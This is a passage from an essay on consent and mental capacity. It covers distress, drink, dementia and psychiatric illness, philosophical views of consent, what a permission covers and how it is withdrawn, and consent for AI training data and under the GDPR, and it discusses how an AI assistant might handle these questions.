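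Jessica's carelessness lowered the consent score in this study, unlike Marvin's in the first two. This is most likely because some participants didn't believe she was as capable as the story stated. One wrote that "it was obvious that she wasn't" in her right mind, whatever the story said. Others thought that surgery must have worn her down. They may have been right to doubt the capacity of a woman in a hospital bed, but some probably inferred that she lacked it because she chose badly. The Mental Capacity Act forbids assessors to judge that someone lacks capacity merely because of an unwise decision. An AI system trained on the participants' judgements could learn to make the same inference. Developers could reduce this risk by asking people to judge a person's capacity before telling them what that person chose.

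## Distress, intoxication, dementia and mental illness

Sweeney's examples of people who might not be in their right mind range from someone who has slept badly to someone with Alzheimer's disease. A panic attack is usually over within half an hour and drunkenness by the next morning, but nobody recovers from Alzheimer's. When the condition is temporary, anyone who doubts a person's state of mind can often ask again later. Waiting does little harm if the decision is whether to sell a camera, but a patient whose doctor wants to open a blocked artery could die during the delay.

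### Panic, pain and grief

Acute distress mostly damages the ability to take in and weigh information. A woman in labour may know what an epidural is but be unable to attend to a list of its risks. In *Maternity healthcare professionals’ experiences of supporting women in decision-making*, an anaesthetist describes a woman screaming "just put it in!" while staff try to explain the risks, and a trainee obstetrician says that the consent process in an emergency "seems like a bit of a sham". These are staff impressions, and nobody tested what the women understood.

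When a woman in labour screams for an epidural, her scream is still good evidence of what she wants. The pain that keeps her from weighing the risks is also her reason for wanting it, so a rule that severe distress invalidates consent would deny her relief for as long as she needed it. The anaesthetists thought it better to discuss epidurals before labour, when a woman can still compare the risks with the pain she expects.

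Trials of emergency heart attack treatments recruit patients within minutes, so researchers have used them to study consent under pressure. Olsson, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, surveyed 414 Swedish patients a week after they had joined such a trial. Of these, 94 percent remembered being asked, and 88 percent had not wanted more information. Asked about enrolling patients first and telling them later, 68 percent said they wanted to be consulted beforehand and only 5 percent preferred to be told afterwards. However, in an earlier survey of more than 700 Swedish cardiologists, 44 percent thought that patients in the middle of a heart attack were in no position to be asked.

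Remembering the question is a weak test of understanding, though. Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Consent*, interviewed 92 American heart-attack patients an average of 2.8 years after they joined a trial. Only 62 percent remembered the trial. The interviewers asked 52 of them what it was about, and three said it compared different treatments.

Neither survey shows what the patients understood when they agreed. A person can follow an explanation, make a choice and then forget both, and the Mental Capacity Act only requires her to retain the information long enough to decide. Dickert and colleagues found no significant link between recall and the time that had passed, although the long delay seems the obvious reason for the poor recall in America. A remark by a 44-year-old woman in *Patients’ experiences of clinical trial participation* is more worrying because it concerns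 understanding rather than memory. She said that during her heart attack she didn't know "what I really signed", though she knew she could withdraw.

Some trials now ask patients for less at the scene and leave fuller consent until later. In *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of paramedic administered fascia iliaca compartment block*, the plan for a study of pain relief for broken hips, paramedics ask injured people to consent only to treatment, and a researcher asks within ten days about the follow-up research. In *Randomised controlled trial of analgesia for the management of acute severe pain*, which compares ketamine with morphine, the paramedic reads out a short text and gives the patient a chance to decline. Written consent comes after the emergency. This lets patients refuse immediately and postpone the agreement that needs more thought. But a patient who merely doesn't object hasn't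 agreed to anything, so until she signs, researchers need another justification for enrolling her, such as the urgency of treating her pain.

Later agreement can't fill that gap. Olsson and colleagues describe a British trial of blood-thinning drugs in which doctors enrolled heart-attack patients without asking and sought consent the next day. Only 4 of 1,829 refused. By then the patients had already received the drug, and refusing would only have removed them from the rest of the study, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would have refused on the operating table.

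There is less evidence on grief and shock. *Research in disaster settings* found that some ethical guidelines name traumatic experience as a possible cause of impaired decision-making, while others warn against assuming that survivors can't choose for themselves. One guideline recommends leaving time between first contacting a survivor and interviewing them.

Delay seems the right remedy when a decision is grave and can wait. A man who asks to die the week after his wife leaves him may understand death as well as anyone, but he may be unable to believe that he will ever feel differently, and this affects how he weighs forty more years of life. Nobody loses much by declining to act on his request that week. But he also has to eat, talk to a solicitor and decide whether to lend his neighbour a ladder. Sweeney's example of someone "very upset about a romantic breakup" does not distinguish between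 these decisions, and a system that treated the man as unfit to make any of them would not help him.

### Drink, drugs and lost sleep

Alcohol impairs decision-making by degrees. A woman who has drunk two glasses of wine may take a risk she would have avoided sober and still know exactly what she is doing, but after ten she may not be able to follow a question. Drinkers can also hold a conversation and remember none of it the next day, so a memory gap doesn't prove that the person was unable to choose.

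The English Court of Appeal considered how drunkenness affects consent in *R v Bree* (2007). Benjamin Bree and a nineteen-year-old student had sex after an evening of heavy drinking. Her memory of the night was patchy, but she said she had not consented, while he said she had. A jury convicted him of rape. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not adequately explained to the jury how her drunkenness could affect her capacity to choose.

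The court held that a person who has temporarily lost the capacity to choose, through drink or for any other reason, is not consenting. She can lose that capacity well before she passes out. But if she has drunk a great deal, can still choose, and agrees, her consent counts. The judges refused to set a threshold number of drinks because alcohol affects people too differently. Jurors therefore have to apply the functional test, with all its difficulty, to a night that both people may remember poorly.

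Some people think drunken consent must count because we hold drunk people responsible for what they do. Heidi Hurd made a version of this argument in *The Moral Magic of Consent*. She reasoned that if a drunk man is responsible for a rape, it would be odd to say that a drunk woman isn't responsible enough to give effective consent. Wertheimer rejects the inference because someone can be answerable for what they do when drunk and still lack the power to release others from their duties.

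An example from surgery makes his point plausible. If a drunk man punches a porter on his way into hospital, being drunk doesn't excuse him, since he chose to drink and the porter had no say in it. If he then signs a form agreeing to have his nose straightened, the surgeon should still wait until morning, even though he is to blame for being drunk. The reasons for blaming him concern the people he might hurt, and they don't entitle the surgeon to take advantage of his condition.

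Wertheimer's argument rebuts one reason for treating drunken consent as valid, but it doesn't show that such consent is invalid. That depends on the consequences of each rule. A strict rule for surgery delays the patient's operation by one night. The same rule for sex would mean that a couple who share a bottle of wine on their anniversary wrong each other, which hardly anyone believes. So the amount of alcohol that invalidates consent may well differ between kinds of decision, even for the same person on the same evening.

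Sweeney puts people who are "drunk/high" on his list without saying how drunk. Suppose a man leaves a pub and tells his assistant to order him a taxi. If the assistant refuses because it judges him too drunk to agree to the fare, he may drive home. The assistant should order the taxi, but it should hesitate if he tells it to sell his car. Sweeney's phrase "chemically-altered mind state" is also too broad on its own, because many people think more clearly on their medication than off it. The definition would exclude everyone who takes an antipsychotic drug unless his next words, "in which one isn't thinking very straight", limit the phrase to altered states that impair thinking.

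Figures on drink, drugs and capacity are scarce. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* used hospital records and found that, of 109 patients with substance misuse disorders whose capacity doctors had assessed, 47 (43 percent) lacked it. But doctors had recorded an assessment for only 3 percent of admissions with that diagnosis, presumably those where they already had doubts about capacity. At a London service described in *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity*, about 2 percent of psychiatric admissions had a capacity assessment that concerned substance use. *Taking capacity seriously* examined disputes before the Court of Protection and found none that named substance misuse as the direct cause of someone's incapacity, presumably because intoxication wears off long before a judge can hear the case.

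Lack of sleep also impairs people by degrees. In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly at a hand–eye coordination task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, and after 24 hours they did about as badly as people at 0.10 percent. This is a good reason not to drive but a much weaker reason to doubt someone's consent, because keeping a pointer on a moving target has little to do with knowing whether one wants to lend a bicycle. Many people are awake for 17 hours on an ordinary day, and parents of a newborn may not sleep properly for months. If tiredness alone meant that people weren't in their right mind, those parents couldn't validly accept an offer to look after the baby.

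### Dementia

People with dementia won't recover, but they can be clearer at one time of day than another, so it may help to wait for a better time. Dementia usually affects memory early, so a woman may understand a question but forget the first half of the answer before she reaches the end. As the disease progresses, she may be unable to compare two pension plans but still able to say that she wants her daughter, not her son, to look after her money. Later still, she may fail to see that the facts concern her at all.

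Capacity falls as dementia advances, though individuals vary a lot around the averages. In a 2011 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, Laura Sessums and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of healthy older people, 20 percent of people with mild cognitive impairment, and 54 percent of people with Alzheimer's disease lacked capacity for medical decisions. The share was higher in the hospital records used in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, where 82 percent of the assessed patients with organic or developmental disorders, a group that includes dementia, lacked capacity. Here too, doctors had assessed only about a quarter of the patients, so the figure describes people whose capacity someone had already doubted.

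According to the review's figures, a system that stopped accepting people's consent once they were diagnosed with Alzheimer's would be wrong nearly half the time. In some cases it would be wrong for years, because people are often diagnosed while they can still make most decisions. What they wrote down before they fell ill may help later, but it doesn't replace asking them while they can answer.

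An AI assistant could ask her the same question in the morning and again in the afternoon without embarrassing anybody. If she gives the same answer each time, with similar reasons, it probably reflects something she wants, even if she remembers neither conversation. But the assistant could also keep asking until she agrees. If she says no at ten o'clock and yes at four, the yes shouldn't override the no merely because it came last and suited whoever was asking.

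### Schizophrenia, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder

Until the 1990s, people had few good measurements to use when they argued about whether psychiatric patients could make their own decisions. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, compared three groups of hospital patients: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each of these 249 patients with a healthy person from the same area who was similar in age, sex, race, education and occupation. Many of the psychiatric patients had been in hospital for less than a week, so their drugs had had little time to work.

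Researchers tested understanding by reading out five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments and asking the person to put them in their own words. They tested appreciation by asking patients whether they accepted that they had the illness and that treatment might help. They tested reasoning with tasks such as choosing between treatments for an imaginary patient, and scored the explanation for the choice. They called a result on understanding or reasoning "impaired" if fewer than 5 percent of healthy people scored that low, and they set a very low passing standard for appreciation.

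| Result (percent of group) | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired understanding | 28.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Impaired reasoning | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Impaired appreciation | 22.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | not tested |
| Adequate on every measure | 48.1 | 76.1 | 87.8 | 96.0 |

About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any one measure, but fewer than half did adequately on all of them, because different patients failed different measures. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which used the same groups, concludes that who counts as impaired depends on which legal standard a court applies. The standards can't be ranked from easy to hard, because one patient may pass for understanding and fail for appreciation while another does the reverse.

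These numbers don't directly measure capacity. Grisso and Appelbaum point out that doctors had kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study, so the groups looked more able than they were. They also suspect that a court would find many of the low scorers competent. These two errors have opposite effects, and their sizes are unknown.

The way researchers explained the information affected how well people understood it. Patients with schizophrenia scored an average of 4.7 out of 10 for understanding after hearing all the information at once, and 6.2 after hearing it again one paragraph at a time. Healthy people improved too, so the benefit isn't specific to schizophrenia. But the improvement means that a poor first answer is weak evidence of incapacity, since the explanation may just have been too long.

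Later research has found similar results. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports that across studies of mixed groups of psychiatric patients, a median of 71 percent could make decisions about treatment. For schizophrenia and similar disorders, the median was 48 percent, with a range of 26 to 67 percent. A less favourable review, cited in *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research*, found that 45 percent of patients in psychiatric settings lacked capacity. People outside hospital do better. More than 70 percent of outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder understood their treatment options, according to *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*.

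A person may be able to make one decision but not another on the same day. *Unwell in hospital but not incapable* (Spencer, Gergel and colleagues, 2018) assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses. It found that 51 percent could decide whether to take part in research, but only 31 percent could decide about their own treatment. This is probably because patients who don't believe they are ill can still weigh up a research project, but can hardly weigh up a drug for that illness.

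Memory and other thinking skills are a better guide to who can decide than hallucinations and strange beliefs are. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research* reports that problems with short-term memory predict trouble with research decisions better than disordered speech and thinking do, and that these memory problems often improve with help. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations* similarly finds that thinking skills matter more than the severity of psychosis. So someone who hears voices but can keep a few facts in mind may be better able to consent than someone who has no obvious symptoms but can't retain those facts.

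Depression is harder to judge because it leaves understanding mostly intact. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, reviewed seventeen publications and found that appreciation is the ability most at risk. In the MacArthur study, depressed patients who dismissed treatment usually said they were too ill for anything to help, which a person with an incurable disease might reasonably say. Hindmarch and colleagues describe John Smith, a severely depressed man with a treatable lung condition. He could probably have repeated every fact his doctors gave him, but he refused medical treatment and died without anyone having tried to cure his depression.

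Whether depressed people can make their own decisions depends a good deal on how severe their depression is. In one study in the same review, 31 percent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment, and other research found that patients with lower mood were more likely to lack it. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* tested 26 women who were living at home with depression, and almost all did well. Capacity often returns, and after a month of hospital treatment, depressed patients were more likely than those with schizophrenia to have regained it. This is a reason to delay a decision with permanent effects if waiting does no harm.

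Tests of ability may miss some of the ways depression undermines consent. The philosopher Carl Elliott, whose work the review discusses, describes patients who understand a risk and know that it applies to them but no longer care what happens to them. Such a patient could agree to a dangerous experiment without risking anything she currently values. Whether her consent would be valid is disputed, and a system that asked only about facts would not detect the problem.

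Sweeney's list includes post-traumatic stress disorder, but almost no evidence supports including it. One study in the review by Hindmarch and colleagues included three patients with the diagnosis, too few to show anything. Researchers routinely accept such patients' consent. Under the plan for *Suvorexant for alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder*, people with both conditions can take as long as they like to decide and can bring relatives. Another trial, *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, accepts consent from people with both the disorder and psychosis but excludes anyone in an acute crisis. These practices don't prove that the patients have capacity, but they suggest that doctors worry more about an acute crisis than about the diagnosis.

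### Excluding people by diagnosis

If a system applies Sweeney's list strictly and ignores the consent of anyone with a listed diagnosis, it wrongly excludes everyone with that diagnosis who can in fact decide.

| 100 people in hospital with | Able people wrongly excluded | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 48 | Grisso and Appelbaum, adequate on every measure |
| Schizophrenia or a related disorder | 48 | Median in the meta-review |
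| Psychosis, deciding about treatment | 31 | Spencer and colleagues |
| Psychosis, deciding about research | 51 | Spencer and colleagues |
| Depression | 76 | Grisso and Appelbaum, adequate on every measure |
| Depression, deciding about treatment | 69 | Study of 67 inpatients |

Accepting everyone would be wrong as well. With the MacArthur figures, it would mean accepting a yes from 52 of every 100 people with schizophrenia and 24 of every 100 with depression who may not be able to decide. If those were the only two policies, the choice would depend on how bad each error is. Excluding everyone with schizophrenia would do less harm if wrongly accepting a yes were more than about 0.9 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one (48 ÷ 52). For depression, it would have to be more than about 3.2 times as bad (76 ÷ 24).

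So a blanket rule isn't absurd for very sick patients facing dangerous decisions, but the asker can usually find out more about the individual. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial* describes a large American drug trial that tested each person's capacity. All 1,447 participants had to show adequate capacity before the researchers assigned them a drug. A rule based on diagnosis would have excluded all of them, because they all had schizophrenia.

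The rule is even less accurate outside hospital, because most people with depression are at home and going to work, more like the 26 women who did well than the inpatients who did badly. It would also miss many people who lack the capacity to decide. *Performing capacity evaluations* estimates that about 25 percent of adults on general medical wards lack capacity for medical decisions. Many of these patients are there for an infection or heart failure.

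Doctors make a related mistake. They usually question a patient's capacity only when the patient refuses treatment. In the largest study that Grisso and Appelbaum cite, about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused. Far more than 7 percent have trouble deciding, so most of those who need help with a decision have agreed to treatment. An AI system seeking permission would be prone to the same mistake of questioning refusals and accepting agreement without checking.

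### Whether an AI system could notice

In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model with no special training used interview transcripts to rate the symptoms of people at high risk of schizophrenia, and did so about as consistently as human raters do. It did better when the interviewer had asked about those symptoms than when the conversation was open. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) applied three openly available models to German interviews about patients' medical histories to look for dementia and depression. The models rated qualities of each person's language, such as clarity, pessimism and lack of energy.

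An ordinary request to an assistant, such as "Sell the camera, thanks", reveals much less about a person's state of mind than a clinical interview does. It has no pauses to measure and hardly any mood. A drunk person may misspell it, but sober people also make typing errors, and autocorrect may remove the errors in either case.

Rating symptoms also differs from judging capacity. The 2025 study used a version of the symptom scale that Grisso and Appelbaum had used thirty years earlier. Among their patients with schizophrenia, the strongest correlation between symptom severity and understanding was −0.41. Squaring that gives about 0.17, so a system that measured symptoms perfectly would account for only about a sixth of the variation in understanding. The correlation between symptom severity and reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

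We also can't assume that a model will base its decisions on its own assessments. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, asked seven language models and 35 physicians and psychologists to judge how well patients with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and whether they should qualify for support. In both groups, the ratings of functioning were not significantly associated with the decisions about support. The models described themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did, but this was unrelated to how consistent they were. A system that says it may be wrong about someone's state of mind is therefore not necessarily more careful.

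None of these studies tested whether a model can tell that a person is unable to make a particular decision. Even a very good detector could be wrong in many of the cases it flags, because most users have capacity. Let *p* be the share of users who lack capacity, *s* the share of those users the detector flags, and *f* the share of capable users it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If a detector caught 90 percent of users who lack capacity and wrongly flagged 5 percent of those who have it, most of its flags would be wrong whenever fewer than about 5 percent of users lacked capacity.

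| Share who lack capacity | Correct flags per 10,000 people | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (the MacArthur schizophrenia group, if every low scorer lacked capacity) | 4,680 | 240 | 95% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.07% | 6 | 500 | 1% |

The last row uses a figure from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These are not rates of incapacity, and users who are drunk or exhausted must be far more common. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's method of detecting such conversations. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 (0.05 percent), those errors would make up most of the 0.07 percent.

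If an assistant froze accounts based on flags that are wrong 99 times in 100, it would do a lot of harm to protect very few people. It would do much less harm if it only asked one more question after a flag. It would also have to monitor everyone's state of mind to raise the flags, which many users would refuse if asked.

The assistant can ask about the decision instead of diagnosing the person. Before it moves a man's savings, it can ask him to say in his own words where the money is going and what he expects to happen next. If he can't, it hardly matters for the moment whether the cause is drink, dementia or a bad explanation. Someone with schizophrenia may answer perfectly well. Asking what someone expects is better than asking them to repeat the facts, because some people, like the woman with gangrenous feet, can repeat facts they don't believe.

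## Explicit permission and what it covers

A man who can say where his savings are going and what he expects to happen next is able to decide about them, but he has not yet agreed to the transfer. He agrees explicitly if the assistant asks before moving the money and he types "yes". Philosophers disagree about what his permission consists of, and his "yes" doesn't settle how much he means to move or whether he will still agree tomorrow.

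### Three views of consent

Suppose the woman with the bicycle sees that her neighbour needs it and decides that he may take it, but the phone rings before she can tell him. On another day, he asks her for it in front of a friend. She says "Of course, take it" to look generous, although she has privately decided that he may not.

On the *mental-state view*, consent is something in the mind, such as a decision to waive one's claim, and speaking only tells the other person about it. On the *behavioural view*, words or gestures are enough, whatever the person had in mind. The *mixed view* requires both the state of mind and words or gestures that express it.

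| View | She decides yes but says nothing | She says yes but has decided no |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | Permission | No permission |
| Behavioural | No permission | Permission |
| Mixed | No permission | No permission |

Most philosophers hold either the mental-state view or the mixed view. Renzo calls the mixed view "behavioural" and treats the purely behavioural view as a minority position. Supporters of the mixed view also disagree about whether the message has to get through. If it does, an email that lands in the neighbour's spam folder gives him no permission, whereas if an attempt is enough, he has permission without knowing it.

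Dougherty defends the mixed view by comparing consent with promising. A promise isn't binding if nobody hears it, and he expects consent, as the mirror image of promising, to work the same way. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) replies that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. Other defenders of the mental-state view compare consent with abandoning property, which they think an owner can do without telling anyone. Renzo finds both comparisons unhelpful, because we can't tell which one fits until we know whether consent needs communication.

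Renzo asks what makes the power to consent worth having. In his main example, a father watches through a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides that his son may have the money. Renzo thinks this counts as consent, because it is valuable to be able to prevent others from wronging us. But the father has adjusted his decision to what his son was going to do anyway, when the son should have been guided by his father's decision.

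Renzo calls such consent *defective*. It removes the father's claim, but the son may still have a duty to apologise, explain himself or give the money back. In *ideal* consent, the giver has waived the claim, there are signs that she has done so, and the recipient acts in response to those signs. A traditional mental-state theorist could say that the son owes an apology just because he meant to steal. Renzo answers with a version in which the son needs the money to prevent a tragedy. The son then isn't to blame, but he still seems to owe his father an explanation. This reply isn't decisive, because anyone who takes money without asking probably owes the owner an explanation, whatever the owner had secretly decided.

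Renzo's insistence on signs matters for systems that predict what people want. Suppose an assistant has learned that a man approves nearly every taxi it suggests. If he decides on a whim to walk today, the assistant will still predict that he wants a taxi, because it relies on his habits. Renzo would not count acting on that prediction as ideal consent, even if predictions turned out to be more accurate than signs in the long run. He thinks respecting a person's choices means responding to the choice that person has actually made.

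### Can words be enough?

Bolinger argues that communicating consent, without cancelling it, normally gives permission even if the speaker doesn't mean it. In Bolinger's example, Arnold asks a surgeon, Beth, for an operation he doesn't strictly need. If her permission depended on what goes on in his mind, no form he signed could assure her that she had it. Operating without permission would seriously wrong him, so she might reasonably refuse, and Arnold would lose an operation he wants. Bolinger leaves open whether a silent decision can also give permission.

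Because people could then consent by accident, Bolinger limits which signals count. It must be public knowledge in the community that the signal means consent, and people must be able to avoid making it without undue burden. A woman who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand has placed a bid, unless the auctioneer can see that she doesn't know the rules. A hand raised at gunpoint is not a bid, since the person would risk being shot by keeping it down. If a nurse mistakenly gives a doctor a consent form that the patient never signed, the doctor has no permission, however good her evidence, because the patient did nothing to signal consent.

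The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Renzo holds that people who deliberately mislead others about their consent forfeit the claim that consent would have waived. So the woman who said yes to impress her friend can't complain that her neighbour took the bicycle, even though on Renzo's view she never consented. The two sides may still disagree about people who say yes carelessly, though Renzo thinks some of them also forfeit the claim.

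An AI system has only signals to go on. It can follow a rule that fits all three views by acting only when the person has given a sign of consent and there is no good reason to think they don't mean it. If the woman says nothing, the system should leave the bicycle alone. Even if the mental-state view is right and the system happens to have permission, taking the bicycle would be reckless.

The views differ when she says yes without meaning it and nobody could have known. If consent requires a state of mind, the system has wronged her, though it isn't to blame, and the company that runs it may owe her compensation. On Bolinger's view, the system hasn't wronged her.

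### What a yes covers

The scope of consent has at least four dimensions: the act, the purpose, the person and the time. A neighbour who has permission to ride a bicycle to the shops may not repaint it, lend it to his son or keep it until Friday. The same dimensions apply when a woman planning to visit her sister on Saturday tells her assistant, "Yes, use my card for the train tickets."

| | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
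|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Paying for the tickets | Paying her gas bill | Paying extra to reserve a seat |
| Purpose | Saturday's visit | Buying tickets to resell | Bringing her sister back with her |
| Person | The assistant | Her flatmate's assistant | A booking site that wants to store the card |
| Time | Today | Next year | Tomorrow, when the fare has doubled |

None of Sweeney's three definitions of rights violations ties permission to a particular act, purpose or time, so they don't help with the last column. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) makes the fullest attempt to supply a principle for what consent covers. *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* (Woodard) sets out the three candidate principles that the book compares.

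If *intention* settles the scope, the woman's yes covers whatever she meant to permit. This gives her the most control, but her assistant can't see what she meant. If *successful communication* settles it, her yes covers what she both meant to permit and got across to the assistant. Dougherty rejects both views because people can permit things they didn't intend to. Woodard illustrates the point with a host who believes a guest has a golden retriever and says, "Please, bring your dog!" The dog is actually a Labrador, but the guest may surely bring it, even if the host had privately resolved to allow no Labradors.

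Dougherty's alternative relies on *evidence*. As Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, reports it, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent if and only if:

1. she has given consent and not revoked it;
2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports reading her as intending her words or behaviour to apply to this act; and
3. the evidence would still support that reading once the recipient had made whatever enquiries he ought to make.

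Evidence of what a permission covers includes conventions, earlier dealings and what the recipient knows about the person who gave it. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on what would happen if the recipient misunderstood that person. For the train tickets, the assistant can take a small booking fee as covered because such fees are normal. It can't assume the same of the doubled fare, because the woman probably had yesterday's price in mind and the assistant could easily ask her.

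The principle replaces Dougherty's earlier account of deal-breakers, which held that a person's unstated objections limited her consent even if nobody could have guessed them. Ichikawa thinks the new account creates worse problems. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor isn't sure that he understood. On Dougherty's principle, the patient has not consented. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that he did understand, the patient has now consented, although he has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check, so a doctor who skipped the check would be treating him carelessly but not assaulting him.

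Ichikawa also imagines a doctor with a foreign degree and a local licence who works among people prejudiced against foreign training. The evidence doesn't settle whether any given patient means to be treated by such a doctor. So Dougherty's principle seems to imply that she commits assault if she treats a patient without first asking about this, even if the patient doesn't mind.

Woodard worries mainly about how people would apply the principle. They have to weigh conventions, personal history, the stakes and the burden of asking, and then decide which evidence both sides must reasonably accept. Two people who disagree about what a yes covered are likely to disagree about those things too.

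Ichikawa seems right that a duty to check is different from a limit on consent, but on either view an assistant should ask before paying the doubled fare. The *Montgomery* test for disclosure would also work for deciding which doubts are worth a question. The assistant should ask about a detail if most people in the user's position would care about it, or if the assistant knows or should know that this user does. Under this test, the assistant would ask about the fare, but the doctor would not have to ask about prejudices.

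### Withdrawing permission

Consent is usually easy to take back, because the person who gave it has made no promise. It is less clear when the withdrawal takes effect. Suppose the woman texts her neighbour "Sorry, I need the bicycle after all", but he sets off before the message arrives. Dougherty and Ichikawa both think that withdrawing consent doesn't require the other person to understand that it has happened. On that view he is riding without permission, though he isn't to blame. Bolinger wants permissions to be stable and not to change undetectably, which would suggest that the neighbour still has permission until the message could reach him.

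An AI agent can keep the delay between someone withdrawing permission and the agent noticing very short by checking for new messages before each step it can't undo. If it's unclear whether someone has withdrawn permission, the agent should pause and ask, since pausing normally does less harm than going on without permission.

Withdrawal applies only to the future. Renzo argues that if people could give or revoke consent to past conduct, nobody could ever be sure of having acted permissibly. So if the woman rings to withdraw consent when her neighbour is already at the shops, she can't make his ride there wrong. He can't ride on to the cinema, but he still has to get the bicycle home, and he may presumably ride it there unless she says otherwise. Renzo also holds that a person can't revoke her consent secretly while deliberately giving the other person reason to think she still consents.

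Some tasks are harder to stop partway through. If a patient withdraws consent after the first incision, the surgeon still has to close the wound, and she should have explained beforehand what stopping would involve. If an assistant has sent 300 of 500 wedding invitations when the bride says "stop", it can't recall them. It should stop, tell her exactly who has received one, and let her choose between finishing the list and sending an apology. It shouldn't send the rest on its own just because a half-sent list looks untidy. When a task includes a step that can't be undone, the person needs to know where that step is before she agrees, because changing her mind afterward will have little effect.

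These points suggest a fuller definition of Sweeney's term "explicit". A person explicitly permits an act if she makes a sign in order to permit it, the sign covers this act by this agent for this purpose at this time, and she hasn't withdrawn her permission.

### Permission to use data or a likeness

Unlike a bicycle lent for the day, a recording of someone's voice may never be returned. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent breaks down for three reasons when people agree to let developers train AI systems on their data.

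The *scope problem* is that nobody can foresee what a generative system will produce. A voice actor may agree to train a text-to-speech system for audiobooks, and the same model could make her voice endorse a politician, give financial advice or spread hate speech. Systems can also infer things that people never disclosed. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the story of a father who complained when the American retailer Target sent his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later discovered that she was pregnant. An algorithm had inferred the pregnancy from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products.

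The *temporality problem* concerns withdrawing consent. Once a model has learned from someone's data, the data's effects remain in the model's parameters, and removing them may require retraining the whole model. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods to reduce the computation this takes. One method divides the training data into separate parts so that developers can remove an item more selectively. None of these methods can recall recordings that a system has already produced and other people have copied.

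Pistilli and Trevelin call their third difficulty the *autonomy trap*. People exercise their autonomy when they consent, but doing so may enable systems that later limit it, for example by classifying them as a credit risk.

These problems are real, but not all of them show that permission has no limits. The woman with the bicycle gives permission only for the trip, even though she can't foresee every street her neighbour will take. Similarly, if an actor agrees only to audiobooks, a company that uses her voice in political advertisements acts outside her consent. She may never find out, though, and such a recording takes almost no effort to produce. She therefore needs someone to enforce the limit more than she needs a complete list of possible outputs. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has moved in this direction with agreements that let performers opt in or out, though Pistilli and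 Trevelin think it is unclear how much these will protect them.

Withdrawal seems the more serious difficulty, because better enforcement can't make a developer do what is technically impossible. A developer that can't remove a person's data should tell her so before she agrees. Her decision would then be closer to a sale than a loan, and she might well refuse or ask for more money. The autonomy trap is less distinctive, because people who take out a mortgage also limit their later choices, and we count their consent as valid if they could see roughly how.

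Data can also belong to several people. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, consider assistants built into messaging services that promise to keep messages secret from everyone but the sender and recipients. They recommend that such features generally stay off until users opt in, and that companies consider how to obtain consent from a group. If one member of a family chat asks an assistant to summarise it, the assistant also reads her brother's messages, and she can't consent to that on his behalf.

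### Why some laws require a clear sign

Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be "unambiguous" and given by a clear affirmative act. The act can be nonverbal, and Recital 32 lists ticking a box and choosing a technical setting as examples, but excludes silence and pre-ticked boxes. Consent must also be specific, so a company that uses data for several purposes needs consent for each. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For especially sensitive data, such as health records, a company that relies on consent must meet the stricter standard of *explicit* consent.

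The European Union's highest court applied these ideas in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49, a German company, had run an online prize draw in 2013. Entrants had to tick a box allowing sponsors to contact them with advertising. A second box, already ticked, allowed the company to place cookies, small files that would track their browsing, on their devices. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

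The court held that leaving the second box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the person had read the text beside it or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the draw wasn't consent to cookies either, because consent has to be specific. The judges did not decide whether consent to the advertising was freely given when entry required it, because the German court had not asked them.

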